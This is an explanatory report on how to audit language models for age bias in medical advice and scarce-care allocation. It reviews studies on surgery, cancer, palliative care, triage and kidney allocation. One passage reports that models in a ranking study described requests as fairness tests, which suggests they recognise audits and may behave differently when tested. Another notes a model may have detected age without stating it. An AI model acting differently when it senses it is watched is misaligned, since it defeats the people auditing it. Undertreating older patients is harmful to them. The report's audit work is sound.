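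A jump can still be correct if a valid guideline has a cutoff at that age, as American guidelines do at 70 for radiotherapy after surgery for low-risk breast tumors. The auditor should therefore repeat the test with a high-risk tumor. A jump there would suggest that the model has extended the rule to patients it doesn't cover, as doctors seem to have done.

As with doctors, the test misses a bias that grows steadily with age. A model would pass even if its recommendation rate fell by two percentage points with each additional year of a patient's age for no medical reason, which would make the rate 50 points lower at 85 than at 60.

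### Comparing answers with a guideline or a panel

To judge whether a model's recommendations are right, auditors need to compare them with an outside standard, either a guideline or the judgment of a panel of geriatricians. The other three designs can't show this, because a model that never recommends a useful treatment would show no age effect, and a model with a large age effect might be overtreating at 60 instead of undertreating at 85. Comparison with a standard is the only design of the four that can identify undertreatment and overtreatment in individual cases, and it can also show when a change with age is correct.

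A test for age bias can miss undertreatment that its own standard allows. In *Instability Floors*, Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026) introduce FairMedAgent, a program for testing medical AI agents, models that carry out a series of steps such as triage, ordering tests and prescribing. They plan to have clinicians define a range of acceptable actions for each decision. But they warn that these ranges come from the same health system whose inequalities prompted the audit, so a model could follow the rules, undertreat everyone and still pass. For example, an auditor who used the Norwegian breast cancer guidelines from before mid-2013 would have accepted a model that routinely left out drug treatment after age 75.

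A panel can rely on trial evidence and the details of the case instead of usual practice, but its members may have the same habits as other doctors, and they often disagree. In *AgentFairBench* (2026), a test of AI decisions in hiring, lending and emergency triage, expert agreement was 92% for lending but only 67% for triage. In *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), 36 medical students judged 800 versions of medical cases. Their agreement was only 0.2 to 0.4, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Suitable experts are also hard to find. By late August 2026, one geriatrician had reviewed four of FairMedAgent's draft ranges, and two of those were outside her specialty.

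### When a model disagrees with itself

Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently. Bellibatlu and colleagues call the rate of disagreement between identical runs the instability floor. They ran 16 invented cases ten times each on a model identified as Claude Haiku 4.5 and recorded six decisions per case. Identical runs disagreed 8.7% of the time (374 of 4,320 comparisons). The rate was 2.2% for sending a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for advising caution with controlled drugs, a decision for which the model had no stated criteria. Across six models, the overall rate ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%.

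If an audit of that first model found that 8% of answers changed between 60 and 85, age might therefore have had no effect at all. But the result would not show that the model was fair either. Let p₆₀ and p₈₅ be the probabilities that the model recommends treatment at each age. Two identical runs disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), which is the floor for that age. When the auditor changes the age, the answers differ with probability

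average of the two floors + (p₆₀ − p₈₅)²

Suppose a model recommends treatment 50% of the time at age 60 and 40% at age 85. If the same question is repeated without changing the age, the two answers will differ 50% of the time at 60 and 48% at 85, an average of 49%. Changing the age from 60 to 85 adds the square of the difference in treatment rates, which is only one percentage point, so 50% of the answers change. The share of changed answers therefore barely reflects a serious ten-point gap in treatment.

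The gap is much easier to see if the auditor counts the changes in each direction separately. In 1,000 cases, the model would recommend treatment at age 60 but not at 85 in about 300 cases, and at 85 but not at 60 in about 200. Without an age effect, the two counts should be about equal, and chance would almost never produce a difference that large. With 100 cases, the counts would be about 30 and 20, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

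Bellibatlu and colleagues recommend that auditors do the following:

- run every version of a case repeatedly, in mixed order
- report each type of decision separately, next to its own floor
- test the direction of the changes
- use the same settings as the product that patients or doctors use

Setting the temperature to zero does not always remove the randomness from a model's answers. It did for three of the four small models that the researchers ran on their own computer, but a model on a commercial service still gave inconsistent answers in 2.3% of comparisons. A temperature of zero also changes what the audit measures, because a drop in the probability of recommending treatment from 51% to 49% would reverse the recommendation every time.

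### Wording, order and the number of comparisons

A model may also change its answer simply because the wording changed, regardless of what the change means. *Compared to What?* (Yang, Levy and colleagues, 2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions from MedQA, and the model DeepSeek-R1 changed 14.9% of its answers. When a sentence was merely rephrased, the model changed 14.1%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The paper also reanalyzed MedPerturb, which had concluded that models react more than clinicians do to a patient's gender and style of writing. Only 5 of 120 tests remained significant after comparison with harmless rewording.

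An age audit needs the same kind of control: a version that keeps the age the same and changes a similar number of other words without altering the meaning. An audit with this control can still detect real bias. Yang and colleagues' method, for example, detected gender bias when models guessed people's occupations from biographies. But they point out that the method measures only how sensitive a model is to a detail, not whether that sensitivity is appropriate. An age audit has to determine both.

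The order in which patients are listed can also affect a model's rankings. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and triage to five models, varying the names to suggest race and gender. When models ranked four people, those listed first gained an average of 0.11 places (interval 0.03 to 0.18), which was about as large as, or larger than, any effect of race or gender on the rankings. An auditor who always listed the 60-year-old first could mistake this advantage for age bias, so auditors have to rotate the order.

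Asking about both patients at once may also hide age bias. When the four people in Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings were identical except for their names, the models ranked them equally. Asked afterward what the request was for, the models usually described it as a test of fairness or bias. They also tied people who differed only in a hobby or neighborhood, so the ties may be a response to identical text and not to race. In either case, a model that ranks a 60-year-old and an 85-year-old equally when comparing them might still treat them differently in separate conversations.

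Large audits also produce false alarms because they run so many tests. A result usually counts as significant if chance would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time. An auditor who compared two ages for ten treatments in each of ten models would run 100 tests and could expect about five significant results even if age had no effect. Young and Matthews made 1,386 comparisons, of which 25 were significant by the usual standard and none remained so after correction for the total number. Reporting only those 25 could have made the models look biased. To avoid this, auditors should choose their main comparison in advance and correct the rest for the number of tests.

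Researchers who find no age bias should report how large a bias their audit could have missed. Young and Matthews showed that differences in estimated pain were smaller than one point on a ten-point scale. But their first study, with only six cases, could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points in how often models recommended strong opioids. Vohra and Ravikiran checked their method by planting artificial gaps in the triage rankings. Their analysis measured a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish gaps of 0.10 or less from zero.

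### How the main audits leave age out

According to Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025), Mahmud Omar and colleagues tested nine language models on 1,000 emergency department cases, presenting each case with 32 different patient backgrounds, and collected more than 1.7 million recommendations. The study appeared in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. TechTarget reports that half of the cases were real and half synthetic, and that the backgrounds were 31 social identities and a control without one. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients described as having high incomes and, without a medical reason, mental health assessments more often for some groups.

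The study did not test the effect of age. In an earlier and smaller version, *Socio-Demographic Biases in Medical Decision-Making by Large Language Models* (Omar, Soffer and colleagues, 2024), the researchers varied gender identity, race or ethnicity, socioeconomic status and sexual orientation. The patient's age stayed fixed in each case, as did the symptoms, vital signs and other medical content. UCSF CODEX's summary of the published version, *Study Finds AI Medical Tools Show Bias*, names race, gender, sexuality, income and housing. Comparing the older and younger patients in these cases would not isolate the effect of age, because they also had different illnesses.

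*Beyond Accuracy* (Purkayastha, Bolla and Nandi, September 2026), an audit of six models, held age fixed in a cruder way. It added a short description of the patient's race and sex to 150 MedQA questions. The models changed 1,097 of 5,400 answers (20.3%) when the description was added. The program that inserted the description was supposed to keep the patient's age if the question opened with one, and otherwise to write 45. The researchers did not repeat the test with other ages.

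At least once, the program also gave the wrong age to a patient whose age was stated, so that one sentence introduced the patient as a 45-year-old white man and then as a 25-year-old woman. One model, MedGemma, changed its answer to that question for four of the six descriptions, possibly because of the garbled opening. Purkayastha and colleagues describe their method as a stress test that does not isolate the effect of race or sex. They also do not compare the 20.3% with how often the models changed their answers between identical runs, so some of the changes are probably random.

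Other audits do not test for age bias. *AgentFairBench* does not cover age, and MedPerturb varies gender, writing style and format. In *EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of gender bias in emergency triage, Young and Matthews removed the patient's name and gender from one set of cases but kept the age. The patients in the six pain cases they wrote for their later study were between 24 and 45 years old.

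Tests for gender or race bias can reasonably keep the patient's age in each case, since doctors need it. But a good result on these tests doesn't prove that a model is fair in general. A model could treat Black and White patients identically and still withhold useful treatment from everyone over 80.

Age does not fit easily into the usual kind of test, as the design of FairMedAgent shows. For some combinations of patient detail and decision, FairMedAgent specifies in advance which direction of difference would be medically defensible. It makes no such exception for age, because emergency staff sometimes underestimate how ill older patients are, while patients near the end of life sometimes get too much aggressive care. Excusing a difference in either direction would hide one of these harms. The program can vary age, but its small pilot compared only race, sex, insurance and command of English.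 A few audits have varied age, including *MedVoiceBias* (2025), which compared models' advice on surgery for patients with young and old voices.

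## Do language models recommend less treatment for older patients?

Some models have recommended less treatment for older patients, but few researchers have tested this, and most of the differences they found were small. In one study, models gave more urgent advice to older patients than to younger ones. No study varied age while holding frailty and prognosis equal, so none can separate bias from a sensible adjustment for age. Developers have since replaced the commercial models in these studies with newer ones.

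### One cancer question at three ages

McDarby, Mroz and colleagues (2024), in *Examining Age Bias in ChatGPT Responses to User Questions About Decision-Making*, tested a situation almost the same as the 82-year-old woman's with the chatbot. They wrote a message from a patient with advanced cancer that ended: "Should I look for other treatments or focus on my quality of life?" They made 24 versions by varying the patient's age (45, 65 or 85), race, ethnicity and insurance, and collected 96 answers from ChatGPT, presumably 32 for each age. Three coders recorded which of nine topics each answer mentioned.

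ChatGPT suggested clinical trials more often to 45-year-old patients than to those aged 65 or 85 (p = 0.01). It also suggested second opinions somewhat more often to younger patients, but chance could easily explain that difference (p = 0.22). Age made no clear difference to how often it mentioned hospice care, palliative care or talking to a doctor about the decision, so by this measure it did not steer older patients toward comfort care. However, the coders counted mentions, so an answer that opened with hospice care would count the same as one that added it at the end.

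The result on clinical trials could matter to patients, because a trial is sometimes the only way to get a new cancer drug. Some trials exclude people above a certain age, which might justify mentioning trials less often for an 85-year-old, but is a weaker reason at 65. The finding may also be a coincidence. When nine topics are compared, chance alone would produce at least one difference this strong roughly one time in ten. McDarby and colleagues do not report percentages, so the size of the difference is unknown. They also do not report the version of ChatGPT, so nobody can repeat the test on the same model.

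### Surgery advice for young and old voices

*MedVoiceBias*, the largest test of age and treatment advice so far, used a speech program to read 170 clinical cases aloud in voices copied from real people, some in their twenties and others aged 60 or over. It played the recordings to six models that accept audio and asked whether the patient needed surgery. The models could answer yes, maybe or no, and only a yes counted as a recommendation.

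Each model gave its decision on surgery both directly and after reasoning step by step, which included naming the likely disease. The table shows how often each model recommended surgery.

| Model | Direct answer, young voices | Direct answer, old voices | With reasoning, young voices | With reasoning, old voices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 3.6% | 3.6% | 8.4% | 5.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.7% | 0.6% | 6.0% | 3.7% |
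| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 25.3% | 17.9% | 16.1% | 8.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-3B | 85.3% | 73.5% | 23.7% | 28.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 16.8% | 14.9% | 25.8% | 22.6% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87.6% | 90.1% | 22.6% | 20.9% |

The largest gap was 11.8 percentage points, in the direct answers of Qwen2.5-Omni-3B. DeSTA2.5 recommended surgery slightly more often to older voices. In relative terms, the most worrying result was from Gemini 2.5 Flash, which recommended surgery about half as often to older voices as to younger ones when it reasoned first.

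The researchers had expected reasoning to focus the models on the disease rather than the speaker. That seems to have worked for gender. Three of the six models had a significant gender gap in their direct answers, and none did after reasoning. But the number of models with a significant age gap rose from four to five. The average size of the age gap barely changed, falling from 4.0 points to 3.7. (The paper's text gives 4.9 points for direct answers, which does not match its table.) Reasoning also reversed the direction of the age gap in Qwen2.5-Omni-3B and DeSTA2.5.

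The researchers suggest that reasoning may have let the models apply general ideas about age and surgical risk. Some of those ideas are correct. Age is often relevant to the risk of an operation, while gender usually is not, so a sensible doctor who heard an old voice might also hesitate more. The researchers did not vary how fit the patients were, so they could not tell whether the models hesitated too much.

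The models also made many errors in deciding on surgery, with only 55.5% to 76.2% of their decisions correct when they read the cases as text. So a lower rate of surgery recommendations for older voices could mean fewer needless operations, more missed operations or both.

The format of the case often affected recommendations more than the speaker's age did. In direct answers, Qwen2.5-Omni-3B recommended surgery in 97.6% of cases when they were presented as text, 75.3% when presented as audio and 14.8% when presented as transcripts of that audio. Apart from some errors, the transcripts had the same content as the text. A model that changes its advice this much for no medical reason might also respond to other irrelevant features of a recording.

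The old voices differed from the young ones in more than apparent age. The recordings of old voices were about eight seconds longer, and a speech recognition program got 8.9% of their words wrong, compared with 6.1% for the young voices. Misheard words might explain part of the age gap in recommendations. GPT-4o-mini never correctly identified a speaker's age when asked, but after reasoning it recommended surgery less often for speakers with older voices. Either it responded to something other than age, or it detected age but did not state it.

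Bellibatlu and colleagues measured random changes between identical runs, but these are less likely to explain the larger gaps because they largely cancel out over the roughly 1,000 answers behind each figure for old voices. Having only six old voices is a bigger concern. The same six speakers read the same cases, but the significance tests treated every answer as independent, so an unusual feature of one or two speakers could make a small gap look more certain than it is.

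### Palliative care for patients aged 30 and over 75

In *Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care*, Akhras, Antaki and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o in July 2024. They wrote the Palliative Care Adversarial Dataset (PCAD), a set of questions about pain relief, access to care, planning ahead and where patients prefer to die. It includes 84 pairs of scenarios that differ only in the patient's age, ethnicity or diagnosis, or a combination of these. In one pair, a doctor asks whether to prescribe opioids to a dying patient in severe pain, who is 30 in one version and 90 in the other.

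Three palliative care physicians judged whether each pair of answers showed bias. They found bias in 19% of their judgments where only age differed, compared with 34% for ethnicity and 11% for diagnosis. The physicians disagreed sharply about age, with individual rates of 8%, 0% and 50%. These percentages imply that only 12 pairs varied age alone, and that one physician found bias in one pair, another in none and the third in six.

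The physicians had attended a training session together, but their agreement on bias across all the pairs was barely better than chance (0.09, where 1 is perfect). This makes it hard to say whether GPT-4o was biased by age. The study also does not report which age group the biased answers would have harmed. Across all 84 pairs, the problem the physicians marked most often was that an answer could lead to care or information being withheld, but this count combines age with ethnicity and diagnosis.

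PCAD also contains 100 loaded questions, many of which assume a prejudice is true. For the questions about age alone, 30% of the physicians' judgments (25%, 25% and 40%) found bias in the answers. Across all the loaded questions, the most common fault was that GPT-4o answered without challenging the prejudice. Such an answer could mislead a doctor who already believes, for example, that old patients feel less pain. These results do not show that GPT-4o would recommend less treatment for an older patient when asked a neutral question.

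### Tests of newer models

Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, the most recent models in any of the age comparisons, gave the oldest patients the most urgent advice. *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage* (Wong, 2026) sent them a message about two weeks of constant headache, blurred vision and morning nausea, which can be signs of raised pressure inside the skull. The patient was a man or woman aged 25, 38 or 65. Each model answered every version 30 times, recommending the emergency room, a doctor's appointment or self-care.

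For men and women combined, Gemini recommended the emergency room to 12% of patients aged 25 and 90% of those aged 65. The rate rose from 52% to 100% for Claude and from 37% to 100% for GPT. Young women had the lowest rates. The models often attributed a 25-year-old woman's symptoms to idiopathic intracranial hypertension, a condition that mainly affects women of childbearing age, and recommended an ordinary appointment. For patients aged 65, they considered other causes that seemed more urgent.

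The models used age to estimate which disease was likely, which is often good medicine. Wong argues that they used age badly here, because the symptoms need urgent investigation whatever the cause. If so, the models' error was to undertriage the young. But Wong tested only one set of symptoms and did not ask clinicians what the right advice was. The study tested only triage, and a model could send a 65-year-old to the emergency room but still advise against an operation after a scan. Also, 65 is well below the ages at which doctors' treatment rates fall most steeply.

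Other recent studies of older patients assessed the quality of models' advice without comparing age groups. In November 2025, Martini (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of the Perceived Accuracy, Relevance, and Safety*, asked ChatGPT 5.1 a set of 50 common questions about conditions such as dementia and osteoporosis, with account settings that described the user as over 70 and in poor health. Ten geriatricians gave the answers a median of 4.32 out of 5 for accuracy and 1.59 out of 5 for potential harm. These are good scores, but a younger user might have received better or more ambitious advice. The questions were also general and rarely raised difficult choices about surgery or chemotherapy.

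An age gap in a model's recommendations can make its advice better or worse, depending on how often the model recommends treatment overall. *The Influence of Patient Persona and Affective Framing on Management Recommendations* compared ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude with a hospital's specialist team on whether to treat unruptured brain aneurysms. The models agreed with the team in 71.6% to 80.0% of cases. ChatGPT recommended treatment too often under all four wordings of the case, and Gemini did so under one. Claude did not lean significantly either way, and no model leaned toward too little treatment. If a model recommends surgery too often at every age, recommending it less often for 85-year-olds could bring its advice closer to the specialists'.

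### Preventive care and the habits of doctors

*Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (Avnat, Yanko and colleagues, August 2026) compared seven models with doctors but contains no results on older patients. Its two invented patients were a woman of 50 and a man of 45. They also had different illnesses, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of age.

The study is still useful because it compares models' answers directly with those of 137 American primary care physicians who took the same survey in 2017. The survey asked which preventive services, such as cancer screening or advice on smoking, a doctor would discuss in a long or a short visit. Each model answered as 137 imaginary physicians whose age, sex and experience matched the original group. The models ranked the services much as the doctors had, with an average correlation of 0.83, where 1 is a perfect match.

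The real and imaginary physicians differed most on services that divided the doctors. In short visits, 38% of the real physicians said they would probably discuss lifestyle topics like diet and exercise, compared with 8.8% of the imaginary ones. This resembles the amplification in the example of the 100 fit patients, and the same could happen with a treatment that only a minority of doctors offer to 80-year-olds.

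However, the match with doctors was partly built into the test, because Avnat and colleagues instructed the models to answer as physicians and to follow the standards of May 2017. A model that gives advice in its own role might have different priorities. Several models also followed the general order of doctors' priorities but still chose services with a greater average benefit in years of life than the doctors did.

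### What models state about old age

Models express few negative views of older people when asked directly. Cheng (2025), in *ChatGPT’s Attitude, Knowledge, and Clinical Application in Geriatrics Practice and Education*, gave GPT-3.5 a questionnaire that medical schools use to measure attitudes toward older patients. Respondents rate 16 statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Six statements are favorable (for example, that most old people are pleasant company) and ten are unfavorable (for example, that treating chronically ill old patients is hopeless).

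Cheng concluded that ChatGPT had less age bias than medical students and doctors in training, although its average over all the statements was 2.7 and theirs was 3.7. A lower average does not necessarily mean a worse attitude, because agreeing with an unfavorable statement is a bad sign, so a simple average mixes good and bad answers. The table compares ChatGPT with two imaginary respondents, one who gives the most favorable answer to every statement and one who gives the least favorable.

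| | ChatGPT | Most favorable answers | Least favorable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six favorable statements | 4.1 | 5 | 1 |
| Ten unfavorable statements | 1.8 | 1 | 5 |
| Simple average of all 16 | 2.7 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Average after reversing the unfavorable statements | 4.2 | 5 | 1 |

A lower simple average is better, and ChatGPT's 2.7 is close to the best possible result. The trainees' 3.7 is higher than even the least favorable answers would give, so the earlier researchers almost certainly reversed the scores for the unfavorable statements before averaging, which puts the two totals on different scales. On the reversed scale, where higher is better, ChatGPT scores about 4.2 and the trainees 3.7. ChatGPT also agreed more than people did with the favorable statements (4.1 compared with 3.7) and less with the unfavorable ones (1.8 compared with 2.8).

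Cheng's conclusion about the questionnaire is therefore reasonable, although the comparison of totals does not support it. In an earlier abstract, *Does ChatGPT Have Ageism?* (2024), Cheng went further and wrote that people should be comfortable trusting ChatGPT's output on aging to be free of age bias. A questionnaire cannot justify that claim, because post-training teaches models to reject openly prejudiced statements, and a model can reject the idea that treating old patients is hopeless while still recommending surgery to fewer of them. The survey of 57 cancer doctors suggested that doctors' stated attitudes and treatment recommendations can differ in a similar way.

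Friendly stereotypes may be more relevant to treatment than hostile ones. *Age-Related Value Orientations in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (Zhang, Ren and Song, 2024) found that six models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, expressed less hostile ageism than people did but about as much benevolent ageism, the patronizing view that older people need protection. *An exploratory semantic analysis of age-related stereotypes in OpenAI’s GPT 4o model* found that GPT-4o described older adults in positive but stereotyped terms. Trying to protect an 82-year-old from the strain of chemotherapy could lead to undertreatment without any hostility. Neither study tested treatment advice, so this link is a hypothesis.

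### When models ignore age

A model can also harm older patients by giving them advice that fits someone younger. This might happen if it leaves out the participants' ages when it summarizes research. For example, a doctor reading a summary of a drug's trials needs to know whether the participants were 50 or 85.

Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Do Not See Age*, tested this with DemogSummary, a collection of 44 published reviews of medical research and the roughly 1,200 studies behind them. Each review is about children, adults under 60, or people aged 60 and over. Three models read the abstracts of the studies in each review and wrote a summary. The researchers checked how many of the age terms in the published review's abstract, such as "older adults" or an average age, appeared in the model's summary. They also used a program to estimate what share of the model's sentences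 the published abstract supported.

| Model | Age terms kept: children | Age terms kept: adults under 60 | Age terms kept: 60 and over | Supported sentences: children | Supported sentences: adults under 60 | Supported sentences: 60 and over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 84% | 81% | 92% | 76% | 82% | 71% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 97% | 78% | 98% | 52% | 51% | 43% |
| Longformer | 91% | 45% | 95% | 44% | 60% | 41% |

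The models kept age terms best in the reviews of older people and worst in those of other adults. That may be because authors mention age more prominently when it is the subject of a review, while "adults" is easy to leave out. But all three models had their lowest share of supported sentences in the reviews of older people. The researchers tested differences between models, not between age groups, so this pattern may be due to chance.

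Counting age terms only roughly measures whether a summary keeps what the studies found about age. A summary that wrongly said a drug prevents falls in older adults would still get credit for the words "older adults". The task was also easier than many real ones, because each review covered a single age group. A doctor may need a summary of trials in which a treatment helped 60-year-olds but not 85-year-olds, and a model could omit that difference while mentioning both groups.

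Telling the models which age group the studies covered had mixed effects. In the reviews of older people, GPT-4.1 Nano added fewer unsupported age terms (4% instead of 14%) but kept fewer correct ones (85% instead of 92%). For other adults, the share of correct terms it kept fell from 81% to 62%.

Studies of direct medical advice have found omissions that matter more to patients. In *Large language models for late-life depression*, ChatGPT, Gemini and the Chinese model Doubao gave plausible answers but sometimes left out risks specific to old age or understated how urgently the person needed help. The models did better on routine questions than on cases involving sudden confusion, several illnesses or self-neglect.

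*Evaluating the Clinical Decision-Making Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence in Common Geriatric Syndromes* (Cassar, Galea and Ferry, 2026) found similar gaps when five geriatricians scored GPT-5 on seven cases. The model earned 63 of 70 points for safety but 55 for completeness. For a dizzy, sometimes confused woman of 84 who took seven medicines, GPT-5 did not suggest checking whether her blood pressure fell when she stood up. For a woman of 88 who had lost weight and needed help with bathing, it offered only one set of criteria for frailty and did not mention assessing her risk of falls. These gaps could lead to overtreatment of frail patients.

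Models sometimes perform better for older people than for younger ones. In *Benchmarking large language models for personalized, biomarker-based health intervention recommendations*, GPT-4o's accuracy score was 0.78 for the oldest group of users and 0.67 for the youngest. But the older users had common heart, bone and muscle diseases, while the younger ones had rarer hormonal disorders, so the difference mostly reflects how familiar the diseases were.

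### Direction, size and consistency

When researchers varied patients' ages and asked about treatment, models recommended less treatment for older patients more often than they recommended more. *MedVoiceBias* includes 12 comparisons, counting direct answers and reasoning separately. Models recommended surgery less often for older voices in nine comparisons, more often in two, and equally often in one. The average difference was 2.7 percentage points. The cancer study found the same pattern in recommendations for clinical trials, but not for comfort care.

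An average difference of two or three points is small compared with the gaps between younger and older patients in hospital records, although those gaps partly reflect real differences in health. The difference also varies by model and prompt. It was much larger in Gemini 2.5 Flash than in GPT-4o-mini, and asking for step-by-step reasoning reversed its direction in two models. A new model may therefore have a different age gap from an older one, or no gap at all.

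The direction may also depend on what the model has to decide. Models in one study recommended fewer operations for older voices, while models in another sent older people with headaches to the emergency room more often. Doctors in the threshold studies similarly performed fewer bypass operations but ordered more tests after a patient's round birthday. Both patterns would make sense if old age is taken as a sign of danger, which is a reason both to investigate and to avoid harsh treatment. This is only a possibility, because it rests on one study of surgery and one of headaches, with no model in common.

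The direct evidence on the decisions of most concern, such as whether a fit 82-year-old should have chemotherapy, is 96 answers from an unidentified version of ChatGPT. The larger surgery study used voices of people aged 60 and over, and its models often misjudged who needed an operation. Neither is enough to tell whether current models recommend too little treatment for healthy people in their eighties.

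## Do language models give older patients lower priority when care is scarce?

In the few tests so far, language models usually chose a younger patient over a much older one when only one could get care. In the most careful test, a version of GPT-5 ranked 90-year-olds below 60-year-olds, although its instructions described them as equally likely to benefit. Philosophers disagree about whether age should count in such a choice, so the preference is not clearly an error. But a hospital that relied on the model would be applying a rule it had never chosen and might not notice.

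### How choosing between patients differs from advising one

When the 82-year-old woman asks a chatbot about her cancer, only her own health and wishes matter, because nobody else's care is at stake. But if a hospital has one free place and two patients who want it and would benefit equally, one of them will miss a useful treatment even if everyone judges the medical facts correctly, so the dispute is about what would be fair.

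A test of scarcity also measures something different from a test of advice. In a scarcity test, the model has to pick one patient, so a preference against older people favors younger ones without changing the total amount of care. A model could recommend chemotherapy to every fit 85-year-old who asks and still rank them all last when treatment is scarce.

### 30,618 choices by one model

In *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, Gandhi and Balas (2026) tested gpt-5-chat-latest, a version of GPT-5 that OpenAI offered to software developers. On 8 October 2025, they had it choose between pairs of invented patients in seven scenarios. The patients competed for a place with a complex care team, home monitoring, intensive social work support, an early specialist appointment, fast access to mental health care, a grant for rehabilitation equipment or money from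 a hospital foundation.

The researchers varied eight attributes: age (30, 60 or 90), gender, race, grooming, occupation, connections to the institution's leaders, public profile and history of donations. Combining these in every possible way gave 8,748 patients, whom they shuffled into 4,374 pairs for each scenario. They told the model that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit. The model had to choose Patient A or Patient B and give each a priority score from 0 to 100.

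No pair differed in age alone, because the researchers discarded pairs with fewer than two differences. To separate the attributes, they fitted an equation to all the choices:

log odds of choosing A = order effect + effects of A's attributes + effects of B's attributes

The order effect is the model's tendency to choose whichever patient comes first, and it was estimated separately for each scenario. The table shows most of the results, averaged over both positions.

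| Patient | Compared with | Odds ratio | Change in chance of selection, in points | Change in priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aged 90 | Aged 60 | 0.23 | −8.9 | −5.1 |
| Aged 30 | Aged 60 | 1.06 | +0.4 | +1.3 |
| Indigenous | White | 16.48 | +30.7 | +16.9 |
| Black | White | 8.07 | +16.3 | +12.9 |
| Asian | White | 4.83 | +12.8 | +9.3 |
| Woman | Man | 2.35 | +6.8 | +6.1 |
| Non-binary | Man | 3.72 | +10.0 | +8.2 |
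| High-status professional | Hourly or service worker | 0.06 | −19.5 | −16.7 |
| Unemployed | Hourly or service worker | 0.68 | −2.6 | −1.7 |
| Friend of a leader | No connection | 0.12 | −19.4 | −13.2 |
| Major donor | Non-donor | 0.09 | −18.0 | −16.3 |
| Large public following | Not publicly known | 0.15 | −16.1 | −10.5 |

The model chose 90-year-olds clearly less often than 60-year-olds. It showed no significant preference between 30-year-olds and 60-year-olds, although 30-year-olds scored slightly higher. Because the test included only three ages, it cannot show where between 60 and 90 the drop begins.

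### Why the two figures for age look so different

An odds ratio of 0.23 (interval 0.22 to 0.25) and a fall of 8.9 percentage points (7.6 to 10.5) describe the same preference. The odds ratio sounds like a much larger effect, and the order effect accounts for most of the difference.

Suppose a model choosing between two identical patients picks the one listed first 95% of the time, or at odds of 19 to 1. If each patient is listed first half the time, both have an average chance of 50%. Making one of them 90 years old multiplies that patient's odds by 0.234. When that patient is listed first, the odds fall from 19 to about 4.4, and the chance of selection falls from 95% to 82%. When the patient is listed second, the chance falls from 5% to about 1%. The average is about 41%. That is nearly nine points below 50%, a gap close to the published figure.

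If the model did not tend to choose the first patient, the same odds ratio would lower the older patient's chance from 50% to 19%, a fall of 31 points. The order effect therefore greatly reduces the measured effect of age. In a hospital, age could matter by more than 8.9 points, because presenting the patients differently might weaken the order effect.

### Favoring some disadvantaged groups but not the very old

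Most of the other results in the table favor patients who usually have less privilege. Wealthy and well-connected patients sometimes get faster or better care in hospitals, but the model marked down donors, executives and friends of the leadership. It favored Black, Indigenous and Asian patients, women and non-binary people, and it favored disheveled patients over casually dressed ones. Gandhi and Balas checked whether one unpopular profession explained the result for occupation, but chief executives, bankers, hedge fund managers, lawyers and surgeons all did far worse than hourly workers, though surgeons did the least badly of the five.

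Unemployed patients did slightly worse than hourly workers, and very old patients gained no advantage, so the pattern is not simply a preference for whoever is worse off. This contrast may help identify the cause, but the audit cannot show where these preferences came from.

The preferences for Black patients and for women also count as unequal treatment by the audit's standard, because the model had no medical reason for them. A prioritarian, who gives extra weight to helping the worst off, might defend some of these preferences, but would have to decide whether a 90-year-old is badly off, perhaps because of frailty or loneliness, or well off because they have already had a long life.

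### What the audit leaves uncertain

The model could not call a tie, suggest drawing lots or pass the decision to a doctor. When two patients were equal in every respect that should matter, only irrelevant details could decide the choice. One of those details was the order of the patients. The model chose Patient A in 76.6% of all comparisons, and the rate ranged from 61.2% to 87.4% across scenarios. Gandhi and Balas acknowledge that their design probably exaggerates the differences that would appear in practice.

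To check consistency, the researchers repeated some prompts 30 times, and 92.9% of the answers agreed with the most common one. A model that always chose Patient A would also give the same answer every time, so the age effect's narrow interval across thousands of different pairs is better evidence that the effect is not random.

The researchers stated that benefit was equal, which brought them closer to a direct test of clinical ageism than any of the studies of treatment advice. But the model may have disregarded this unlikely statement and assumed that the older patient had less time to benefit. Ignoring clear instructions would still be a fault, though a different one from valuing older people less. The results also cover only one model on one day.

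### Who gets the kidney

*Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026) compared nine models, including GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, with people who had faced the same choices. In the first experiment, two patients needed the same kidney and differed in age (18 to 90), drinking habits or number of dependents. When only age differed, the models generally chose the younger patient, as most people did.

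Each model's answers were much more uniform than people's. Across the 14 choices in this experiment, 17% of people's answers went against the majority, while the share for individual models ranged from 0.2% to 6%. As in the example of the 100 fit patients, a choice that a minority of people make can be almost absent from a model's answers. Offering a coin flip as a third option changed little, because models seldom chose it and people chose it much more often.

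A second experiment tested how much age matters relative to other attributes. Patients were 30 or 70, drank once a month or five times a day, and were either healthy or in remission from skin cancer. The 289 human participants generally gave age more weight than drinking, but could prefer a 70-year-old to a 30-year-old who drank heavily and had had cancer. DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1 always preferred the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Many other models gave drinking more weight than age, so they gave age less weight than people did.

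These choices are less direct evidence of ageism than the GPT-5 audit, because the patients would not necessarily benefit equally from treatment. A 30-year-old would probably live longer with a new kidney than a 70-year-old, so choosing whoever would gain the most years of life would also favor the younger patient.

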